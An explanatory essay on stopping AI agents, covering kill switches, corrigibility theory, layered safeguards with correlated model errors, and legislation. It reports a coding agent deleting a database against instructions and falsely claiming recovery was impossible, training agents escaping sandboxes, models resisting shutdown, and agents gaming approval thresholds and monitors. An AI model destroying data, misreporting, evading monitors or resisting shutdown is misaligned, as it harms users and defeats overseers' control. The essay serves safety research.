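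The agent may also be wrong about what its operator can undo. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions not to change anything. It then told him that restoring the data was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restoration worked. Operators need records of an agent's actions that do not come from the agent.

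Staged commitment is probably the most useful of the four, because it leaves the irreversible step until last. An agent can read 200 invoices, match them to orders and draw up the payments, and no money leaves the company if someone stops it before the payments are released. However, an optimiser may find a way to avoid the checks between stages. If payments above $1,000 need a person's approval, an agent rewarded for speed could learn to split a payment of $5,000 into six smaller ones. A limit on the daily total to each supplier would close that gap, but the agent might find another.

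Handing over to a person works only when the person has enough time to understand the situation and act. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that if a decision has to be made in milliseconds, the only suitable fail-safe is something like a dead man's handle. Even a few minutes may not be enough. The crew of Air France flight 447 had less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and did not recognise the stall. An agent that has spent six hours reorganising a company's records could hand them over in a state that takes a person all day to understand.

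Sometimes it is safer to let an agent finish. If it has moved half of a shop's orders to a new system, stopping may leave staff with two incomplete lists, while another ten minutes would give them one complete list. As with a take-off, designers can mark in advance where stopping is safe and where the agent should continue to the next stopping point. But if operators let an agent continue once it has passed a certain point, an agent rewarded for finishing gains by reaching that point before anyone checks. Long tasks therefore need stopping points close together, and a check before each stretch that the agent has to complete. They also need an agent that stops when told to, which is a separate problem.

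### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article permits fail-safe plans but does not require them. The Act's introductory text describes these plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must, where appropriate, be able to halt it "in a safe state", but the Act does not define a safe state.

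An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 does not apply directly to robotaxis. It also does not cover an agent merely because the agent is powerful or can spend money, so an agent that pays a company's invoices is generally not covered.

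## Does an emergency stop work for AI?

An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger and acting, unlike a dead man's handle, which works even if nobody has noticed. In a factory, the emergency stop is usually a red button on a yellow background, and the international standard ISO 13850 specifies how it must work.

An emergency stop button must be within easy reach, and anyone who sees danger may press it without asking permission. It overrides every other command, whatever the machine is doing. After someone releases the button, restarting the machine takes a separate, deliberate step. Pressing the button cuts power to the motor by forcing electrical contacts apart, even if heat has partly welded them together. Some machines, such as those with heavy spinning drums, brake under power for a moment before losing it. Designers normally wire the circuit so that a broken cable also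 stops the machine.

An emergency stop also depends on the machine not trying to prevent its use. Machine builders have never had to design for this, because a stamping press cannot predict that somebody is about to reach for the button, and it has no goal that interfering would serve.

Engineers use an emergency stop to supplement guards, never to replace them, because the accident may already have happened by the time somebody presses it.

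### Cutting off a model

An AI agent runs on inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Most agents are ordinary software that sends requests to a model, often in another company's data centre, and carries out the actions the model returns. Blocking those requests is the closest equivalent to cutting the power to a motor, because the software soon has no new actions to carry out.

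The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations on 20 August 2026 to make sure they can halt AI agents immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' network access and communications with the model's infrastructure (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Ending an agent's program may not be enough, since the agent may have started other programs elsewhere. The advice is interim, and the NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace it.

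A typed instruction to stop is much weaker than blocking the network, because the model receives it as more text to interpret alongside its task. Blocking the network doesn't depend on the model's interpretation, so only this kind of stop overrides everything else as a factory's emergency stop button does.

Few organisations seem to have a tested emergency stop. IT Pro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it has an interest in the result, but it had forecast a figure of only 60%.

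People must also be able to reach an emergency stop in time. OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes to check a serious alert. In that time, an agent that acts every two seconds would take 900 actions, and 700 such agents would take 630,000. An automatic stop would be faster, but every false alarm would halt useful work.

### Copies, backups and customers

Unlike a stamping press, which is in one place, a model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive.

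Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that nearly all AI systems currently run in third-party data centres, where disconnecting users or shutting down the building would stop them. A model on somebody's own device is harder to stop, because the command has to reach the device and the owner may have disabled the stop function. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot stop the copies that other people run. Gulf News suggests that any promise of a shutdown should come with an explanation of this limit.

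Data centres also have equipment designed to prevent sudden stops. The Indian Express (2026) notes that large AI services run across many sites, with backup systems that preserve their work in a power cut. If someone cut the electricity at one site, the backup systems would treat it as a fault and might move the work to another. A dependable stop therefore has to go through the software that assigns work to the machines, which is more complicated than opening a pair of electrical contacts.

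Stopping a model also affects everyone who relies on it. In 2026 the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Mondaq reports that Anthropic could not separate them from US users, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order shows that a government can stop a hosted model, but also that doing so can cut off users the order does not cover.

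In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot argues that an organisation should be able to revoke one agent's passwords and its access to a particular database while everything else keeps running. Giving each machine in a factory its own stop button works similarly. But a narrow stop requires someone to know which agent is misbehaving and what it can reach. There may not be time to work that out when hundreds of agents are sharing what they found, as in OpenAI's tests in July. A broad stop doesn't require that knowledge, so an organisation probably needs both kinds.

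Attackers can also target the stop itself. A factory button works only for someone standing next to it, but a remote stop accepts commands over a network. An attacker who gained control of it could switch off services that hospitals or banks depend on. One precaution is to require two people to approve a shutdown. If each can be reached in time 90% of the time, independently of the other, both will be available only 81% of the time. If either could act alone, at least one would be available 99% of the time, but an attacker would then need to steal only one person's authority. Factory designers don't face this choice because almost nobody gains by stopping a press.

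### Why a system might avoid the switch

Stuart Russell explains the problem with a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose the robot scores 100 points for finishing the task, and there is a 20% chance that someone will stop it first. Its expected score is 80 if it leaves the switch alone, but 95 if it can disable the switch at a loss of 5 points. This gives it a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death or wish to survive, and the same is true of almost any task.

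A system that does not plan could still learn to avoid being stopped. Interrupted attempts earn no reward, so training may strengthen whatever makes interruptions less likely. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that this depends on the learning method. One common method, Q-learning, estimates what an action would be worth if the best available actions followed it, so interruptions do not lower its estimates in the long run. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the actions that actually followed, and can learn to avoid interruptions unless its designers modify it. The result is encouraging for systems that learn by trial and error, but it doesn't cover a system that knows about the switch and plans around it.

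In experiments, some advanced models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, although researchers disagree about how much this reveals about ordinary use.

### The off-switch game

One possible solution is to make the system unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure exactly what that is.

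Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the person with a chance of 0.8 and −10 with a chance of 0.2, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth

$$\begin{aligned} \text{act at once:} \quad & 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-10) = 6 \\ \text{defer to a perfect judge:} \quad & 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8 \\ \text{defer to a judge who errs 30\% of the time:} \quad & 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times (-10) = 5 \end{aligned}$$

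A perfect judge allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot gains by leaving its off switch enabled. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time, they stop many good actions and allow some bad ones, so the robot does better by acting without asking.

In this example, deferring to a judge with error rate $e$ is worth $8 - 10e$. This equals 6 when $e$ is 20%, which is also the chance that the action is bad. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot benefits from deferring only if the judge is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good would therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

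This makes the switch least dependable when it may matter most. As a system learns more about what people want, it has less to gain from asking them, and a very capable system might reasonably rate human judges as poor. Its confidence may be mistaken, however, which weakens the case for letting a system go ahead because it knows better. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of its action but such actions are good only 80% of the time, and the judge errs 10% of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from deferring, so it acts. It gets 6 on average, when deferring would have given it 7.

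In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which a programming error in what an AI system believes about human values removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for designs in which shutdown depends on much less of the system being correct, such as one verified part of the software. A factory's emergency stop button has that advantage, because it works even if the rest of the machine's controls are faulty.

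### Agents with nothing to gain from resisting

Another approach changes what the system gains or loses when someone presses the button, without changing what it knows. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked for an agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and builds other systems only if they obey the button too. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it.

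The obvious design gives the agent one goal, $U_N$, for normal work and another, $U_S$, for shutting down once someone has pressed the button. If normal work scores 100 and shutting down scores 10, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down scores 200, it has a reason to get someone to press it. Soares and colleagues examined a way to balance the two by adding compensation to the score after a press:

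$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}] & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

The agent's expected score across both cases is $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$. This expression does not include the probability of a press, so the agent gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely.

But the agent now plans as though nobody will ever press the button, and would bet on that even at terrible odds. It can also gain by influencing when people press it. Suppose a project is equally likely to end well, worth 100 to the agent, or badly, worth 20. If presses are unrelated to how the project goes, the agent expects 60. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the project is going badly, its expected score rises to 100, because it counts only the cases without a press and those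 all end well. The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues considered fixes, but none of their proposals met all the requirements, and they left the problem open.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting some ordinary-looking conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. One condition is completeness, which requires the agent to either prefer one of any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping this condition, so that the agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between a shorter run and a longer one. An indifferent agent would start to prefer the longer run if it were made slightly better, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference.

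Under uncertainty, he wants the agent to compare its options separately for each length of run. Suppose blocking the switch costs 1 point and raises the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%:

| | Score in a short run | Score in a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Block the switch | 9 | 99 | 90 |

An ordinary maximiser compares 55 with 90 and blocks the switch, while Thornley's agent compares 10 with 9 and 100 with 99 and leaves the switch alone. Thornley's agent can still be useful, because it tries to do its job well for as long as it runs.

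In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tried to train such agents. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. Training reduced an agent's reward each time it repeated a run length it had already chosen in the same series. In a simplified version, each round is worth 1 point, and each repeat of a length multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9. Over ten rounds, an agent that always chose the long run would earn about 6.5 points, and one that chose at random would earn about 8.0. The agents could not remember earlier rounds, so they could not alternate between lengths, and choosing at random was the best policy. They learned to choose short and long runs about equally often and to collect most of the available coins in either. Agents trained with ordinary rewards also collected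 coins well but settled on one length.

These agents therefore pressed the delay button about half the time, which is not what people want from an emergency stop. Thornley answers that resisting shutdown in the real world nearly always uses some resources, and that his agents would not give up even a small amount to do it. That is a reasonable prediction from the theory, but choosing lengths at random on a grid is fairly weak evidence for it. The protection also fails if blocking the switch helps with the task. For example, the agent would disable a monitor if doing so freed some computing power and raised the scores in the table to 11 and 101.

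John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a deeper objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often gain by committing in advance to a rule that fills them, which would give it ordinary preferences again. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a decision rule that protects such agents from exploitation and, he argues, leaves at least some of the gaps in place. This dispute is about ideal agents. Present training methods are a more immediate obstacle, because they mostly reward finishing tasks, which usually requires running for longer.

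### When developers stopped their own systems

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after the breaches of summer 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

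OpenAI's stop in September was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

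A company that controls the computers can stop a training run by ending a program, so the main delays in these cases came from people. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after an early alarm, and they noticed the attack on Hugging Face only days after it had ended. Staff watching thousands of agents have to recognise danger from logs, whereas a factory worker can see a hand caught in a press. The staff then have to decide whether the danger justifies interrupting expensive work.

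The August pauses, and Anthropic's pause on releasing new models in November, were also easier than a real emergency stop would be. The companies chose when to begin, and their customers could keep using existing products. The pauses therefore provide little evidence of whether, or how quickly, a company would withdraw a model that millions of people rely on. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to restart, while competing with firms that might not have paused.

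### Should a government have the button?

A developer may hesitate to stop its own AI system, so someone else might need the power to do it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be halted safely through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but this duty does not apply yet and does not cover models simply because they are powerful. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, protect the models and report serious incidents but, as TechRadar notes, does not mention a stop button.

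The most detailed proposal in the United States is the AI Kill Switch Act. Congressman Ted Lieu's office announced it on 23 July 2026, with support from both parties (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The sponsor's draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off one or all users, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

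The draft addresses several weaknesses of a single switch quite well. It asks the department to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, and to take account of the risk to critical infrastructure. Inspectors would check that a company had carried out an order. The draft counts a system interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from monitors as a serious incident, so officials would not have to wait for deaths or financial damage before acting.

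But the draft's definitions leave two gaps. They exclude incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the attack on Hugging Face because it began in a test. The draft describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, but the text is unclear on this. The draft also applies to companies that make the technology available to others, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

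Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. That would ruin a company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay while it contested the order, although the government could also take it to court.

The bill had stalled by late September, according to The Indian Express. Supporters of a separate AI Emergency Button Act tried to hurry it through the Senate on 16 September, but the Senate blocked the attempt, IT Pro reports. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill with the same name in the House eight days later. Any such bill could take months to become law, according to IT Pro.

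In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down. He worried that rules covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" (PYMNTS, *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*). On 18 September 2026 he signed an order asking experts to reconsider the idea of a "kill switch". The order did not itself require companies to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). One proposal it put to the experts was to have an independent organisation keep verifying that the switch works (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

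The panel's 18 November report recommended that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also recommended requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December. The demonstration may be the most valuable part, because a company can't know that its shutdown works without testing it.

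The British government has rejected proposals for an AI kill switch. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, as a last resort. It would also have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the government told the BBC in September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

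The government has since asked for other powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

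The government is right that a British shutdown order would have limited reach, since most frontier models come from American companies and the order would not stop copies running in Texas. The power could still matter a great deal if a dangerous agent were running in a British data centre, or attacking from one. A factory's emergency stop is likewise worth having even though it does not stop the machines in the factory next door. The government's argument is a good reason not to rely on a national switch alone, just as engineers do not rely on the emergency stop alone to make a press safe.

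## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one?

Because any single safeguard can fail, engineers layer several together, an approach called defence in depth. Its best-known illustration comes from *Human error* (2000), in which James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, compared each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses, which constantly open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

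Reason gave two causes of holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by the people doing the work, such as a nurse picking up the wrong syringe. Latent conditions are weaknesses already present in the workplace, such as understaffing. Latent conditions particularly threaten layered defences because one of them can open holes in several slices. On an understaffed ward, a tired nurse is more likely to choose the wrong drug, and a second nurse is less likely to be free to check it.

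The misunderstanding behind Anthropic's misconfigured 2026 tests was a weakness of this kind, because it both left the sandbox open and gave the models a false reason to think their targets were not real.

### The price of a shared cause

Dung and Mai illustrate the appeal of layering safeguards with an example of ten that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. A single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would fail a hundred million times as often. But if the ten always fail together, they fail one time in ten, as often as one safeguard alone.

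Real safeguards usually lie between these extremes. Reliability engineers often use a correction called the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all of them. If $n$ safeguards each fail with probability $p$, the chance that they all fail is about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900.

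| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, a third safeguard hardly helps, and no number of safeguards can do better than 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction would improve the original pair to about 1 in 1,700. An engineer in this position should look for shared causes before adding another layer.

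### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers hoped to get independent failures by having several people write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* directly tested this idea.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their results with those of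 a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases if they had failed independently. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

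About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but can fail with a computer's limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such failures.

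The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all addressed the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

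Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that safeguards fail independently in the most critical systems, where the required failure rate is extremely low. To be 95% confident that ten safeguards fail together less than once in ten billion trials, someone would have to observe about 30 billion trials without a joint failure.

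### Seven techniques, seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for common causes of failure among seven techniques for aligning AI systems:

- **Human feedback** (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- **AI feedback** uses another model's judgements, based on written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, which may learn to outperform its supervisor.
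- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- **Scientist AI** replaces the agent with a predictor.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

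They then judged which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost (the safety tax) | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
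| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly elsewhere | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

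Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current training methods, but a developer who used all three would still be exposed to five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai cite some experimental evidence for this concern, a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Several standard methods, including human feedback and training against attacks, failed to remove the trigger even in combination.

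Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Together they cover every condition except the last, though debate's safety tax is uncertain. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice or that it combines well with current training. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the other conditions but have the highest safety tax, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to agents like Thornley's.

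Their main advice is to favour techniques that fail under unusual conditions, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. One candidate for a second layer fails only 5% of the time, but in four out of five of those cases the existing safeguard fails too, so both fail together 4% of the time. Another candidate fails 20% of the time, but independently of the existing safeguard, so both fail together 2% of the time, half as often as with the first candidate.

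Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and their table and text disagree in places. The table doesn't list deception or collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but according to the text it may be prone to both. The table's entries are judgements without probabilities. Two techniques that may fail under the same condition will not necessarily fail together. Techniques that fail under different conditions are not necessarily independent either, since a sudden jump in ability could lead to both deception and collusion. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no clear weakness in the table, but if developers refused to pay for Scientist AI, only representation engineering would be left to deal with deceptive models.

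### When one model checks another

Shared errors are easier to measure when models answer factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because certain wrong answers are more tempting and would probably mislead people too. More worryingly, the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

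Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, it compares how often two models are both right or both wrong ($c_{obs}$) with how often this would happen by chance ($c_{exp}$):

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{exp}$ is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and they are both wrong on 5.5%. A company that used the second model to catch the first one's mistakes would then miss 55% of them, compared with the 10% it would expect to miss if the errors were independent.

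A model used as a judge also tends to favour models that resemble it. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

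Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how the meanings of two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

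Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, as the correct answer, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, would be equivalent to 2.1. Combining models from different companies may not help much more than combining models from one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between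 leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. Errors were less correlated between leading and open-weight models than within either group, so a panel that mixes the two may do better. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge.

All of these are tests of knowledge and judgement, not of catching an agent that is doing something harmful. A panel that votes also differs from a series of barriers, in which any one barrier can stop the hazard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If any one monitor could block an agent's action, far fewer errors might get past them all, but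 there would be more false alarms. Ten independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions would together block about 40% of harmless actions.

### An opponent that looks for the gaps

Several imperfect safeguards may protect less well against an optimiser than against accidents, because an optimiser can search for an action that gets past all of them. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 1% of harmful actions. A harmful action chosen at random has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. But if an agent has ten million harmful actions to choose from, about ten of them will get past all three, and a thorough enough search will find one. If the safeguards share weaknesses, more harmful actions will get past all three and the search will be shorter.

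Training can do this searching too, if developers reward a model for satisfying its monitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that monitoring can become unreliable when developers optimise a system using the monitor's scores. It also says that safeguards are imperfect, especially against attacks optimised to defeat them, and that attackers still succeed at a high rate despite developers' progress.

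Layers are still useful against an opponent, because they raise the cost of an attack and give the defenders time to notice it. Suppose each attempt has a probability $s$ of getting through and a probability $d$ of leading the defenders to shut the attacker out. The chance that the attacker gets through first is about

$$\frac{s}{s+d}$$

If $d$ is one in a thousand and each safeguard independently misses 1% of attempts, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time against one safeguard, 9% against two and 0.1% against three. Even a weak alarm is therefore valuable when the attacker needs many attempts.

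This calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts and that somebody uses the time the layers provide to act on the alarm. Neither was true at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the agents shared what they had found and staff let the tests continue after an early warning.

### Making safeguards fail differently

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards rely on partially independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all. For an AI agent, one monitor could read the agent's written reasoning while another checks only its network traffic. If the reasoning were misleading, the traffic might still reveal a problem. For independence between models, a developer could pair a neural network with a short list of permitted addresses, which does not depend on any model's judgement. Independent authority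 could mean that the person who can stop a test does not report to the team that wants to finish it.

Developers are unlikely to get this kind of variety by chance. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers search systematically for failures that could affect several parts at once, then change the design to remove them or make them less likely. They mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They also warn that redundancy can make a system less reliable, because it adds components that can fail.

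OpenAI lists defence in depth among the core principles of its safety work, and Google DeepMind relies on it in its plans to prevent misuse, according to Dung and Mai. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers increasingly combine models trained to be safe with filters on inputs and outputs and other monitors. The report defines defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers", but filters built from similar language models may overlap heavily without being very independent.

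Layers outside the AI system are more likely to fail for different reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares them to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. Its examples for biological weapons include controlling the materials an attacker would need and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice still has to get an order past the DNA supplier, whose checks do not depend on the chatbot. According to the report, defence in depth is likely to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and less with risks to society as a whole. The report also finds little concrete evidence of how well most of society's defences work against AI risks.

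## How could anyone show that a bound holds?

A safeguard that has never failed may be very good, or it may never have faced a hard enough test. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean record proves. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and a tester sees no failures in $n$ independent trials. The chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tester cannot yet rule out with 95% confidence:

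$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

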